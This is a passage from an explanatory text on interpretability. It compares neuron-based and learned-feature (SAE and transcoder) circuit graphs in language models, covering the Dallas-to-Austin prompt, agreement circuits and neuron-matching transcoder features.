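The researchers tested the diagram by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the intervention method guarantees some of those feature changes.

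For the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this from a model that had only memorized the link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this is one of those successes.

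### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the hidden activations of its MLP blocks. Each neuron already had a description written by a language model. They kept every neuron whose contribution was at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the five likeliest next tokens, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

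| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | One mainly to Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | One to statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | One mainly to Houston, one to various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All have "capital" in their descriptions |
| Say Austin | 3 | One to words ending in "un" |

Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and the one for places in Texas could have gone in the "Texas" group. A viewer who sees only the six group names would think the model separates the city from the state more cleanly than these neurons do.

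Arora and colleagues call the match with the feature graph striking because the model and the units are both different. But they knew the groups from the earlier study and chose neurons by their descriptions, so some resemblance was likely. The diagram also leaves out the other 234 neurons that contributed to the answer.

Steering provides better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. However, multiplying activations can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what is already there. It can't replace Texas with California,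 so the evidence for the middle step is weaker than in the feature graph.

### How many neurons a behavior needs

Arora and colleagues also measured how many units it takes to account for a simpler behavior, subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Some test sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind of unit in Llama 3.1 8B, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept those with the highest scores as the circuit, and replaced the others with their average activations.

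Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when every unit outside the circuit is replaced by its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.6, and averaging every unit leaves no preference, then faithfulness is 0.9. A second test is to average the units in the circuit instead, which should remove the preference.

Arora and colleagues scored units by integrated gradients, a method that moves a unit's activation in steps between its values on the two sentences of a pair and averages the slope of the output along the way. With these scores, circuits of hidden activations, which have a privileged basis, were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

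Another scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. For example, the function SiLU computes xσ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. At x = 2 it gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. RelP uses 0.88 as the slope, so it credits the input with 1.76, exactly the output. The true slope there is 1.09, and multiplying the input by it would give 2.18, which is more than the output.

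With RelP, a circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. RelP only slightly improved the results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it did not improve the results for SAEs trained on the residual stream. A comparison between kinds of unit can therefore depend on how researchers choose which units to keep.

The experiment shows that a circuit can need as few neurons as SAE features, but not that people can read the neurons as easily. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them. The connections are a bigger problem, because keeping more than 80 percent faithfulness took about 100,000 edges even for this simple grammatical task.

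### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, so neurons and learned features partly overlap as ways to divide up a layer.

In the models Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, a neuron takes the dot product of its input with each of two input vectors, passes the first result through a function such as SiLU, and multiplies it by the second. Dot products of 3 and 2 give an activation of about 6, while 3 and −2 give about −6. They therefore treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units, each with its own encoder vector, which is the sum or difference of the two input vectors. A feature matches a neuron if their encoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in some analyses) and the feature's decoder vector is equally close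 to the neuron's output weights.

The table shows, for each third of the network, the share of features in attribution graphs that match neurons. It covers four of the nine transcoders tested this way. The graphs keep the 25 most influential features per token.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 30% | 72% |
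| Qwen 3 14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 16% | 38% |

In late layers, the share was at least 40 percent for every transcoder except the one for Llama 3.2 1B. In early layers it never exceeded 33 percent, even in larger graphs.

Features that match neurons are active much more often than others. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, they make up about 7 percent of one dictionary but 53 percent of the features active on a typical token. Many of the features a viewer sees can therefore match neurons even if most features in the dictionary do not. This is compatible with Templeton and colleagues' finding that most SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet had no closely correlated neuron, because they counted every sampled feature equally, however often it was active.

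One neuron can match several features. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron typically had two features, one for each side, and sometimes an extra copy. The features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so they behave like stricter versions of the neurons. In another layer, two features matched the same side of a neuron that tracks the model's position in a line of text. Their activity peaked at slightly different positions, so a viewer could easily mistake the one neuron for two detectors.

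### What a match tells a viewer

If a feature graph and a neuron graph of the same model agree in late layers, some of their nodes could be the same units under different labels, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. The two Dallas graphs come from different models, so we can't tell from them whether this happened there. A feature page could show the closest neuron and both similarities, which would let a viewer compare the two sets of examples.

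A match with a neuron is also some evidence that a feature reflects the network's own computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder's output and the real MLP block's output respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.3. It was the same when they used only the features that match neurons, and 0.05 when they used only the others.

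Many features that don't match a neuron still recur across training runs, so they aren't necessarily artifacts. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders with different random seeds and looked for stable features, meaning those that appeared in both runs. With TopK, 48 to 78 percent of the stable features matched neurons, depending on the size of the dictionary. One JumpReLU dictionary had 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 features that matched neurons, so at most about a fifth of its stable features could match neurons.

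Their study of arithmetic has a similar complication. They found 87 features involved in addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons already known to matter. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 percent. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard those 24 as artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, so the 24 seem to matter when the others are missing.

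### Where learned features have the advantage

Learned features are most useful in early layers, where few of them match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the feature and the neuron that best separated text containing the phrase from text containing only one of its words. The text that most activated the feature contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with zero for the neuron. The neurons were still informative, but no viewer could have named the phrase from their top examples. But the advantage of features depends on the transcoder they come from. One for Qwen 3 4B scored only 21.7 percent, and another, with a plainer design, scored 2.6 percent.

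A feature can also combine several neurons into one readable node. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons, and one of these features responded only to red. Someone reading the neuron graph would have to work out what the three neurons had in common. More generally, a language model could tell neurons apart about as easily as features when it saw only their strongest examples, but less easily when it saw examples from the whole range of activation. The human ratings of random units also favored features.

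Cross-layer features also make graphs shorter. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

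The shorter path can also hide something the model does. In the longer graph, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the shorter, cross-layer graph cannot show this exchange, and is unfaithful if the exchange happens in the model itself. A viewer can start with the shorter graph to see which concepts led to the answer, but finding out which layers contributed to it requires units that stay within a layer, such as neurons or the features of an ordinary transcoder.
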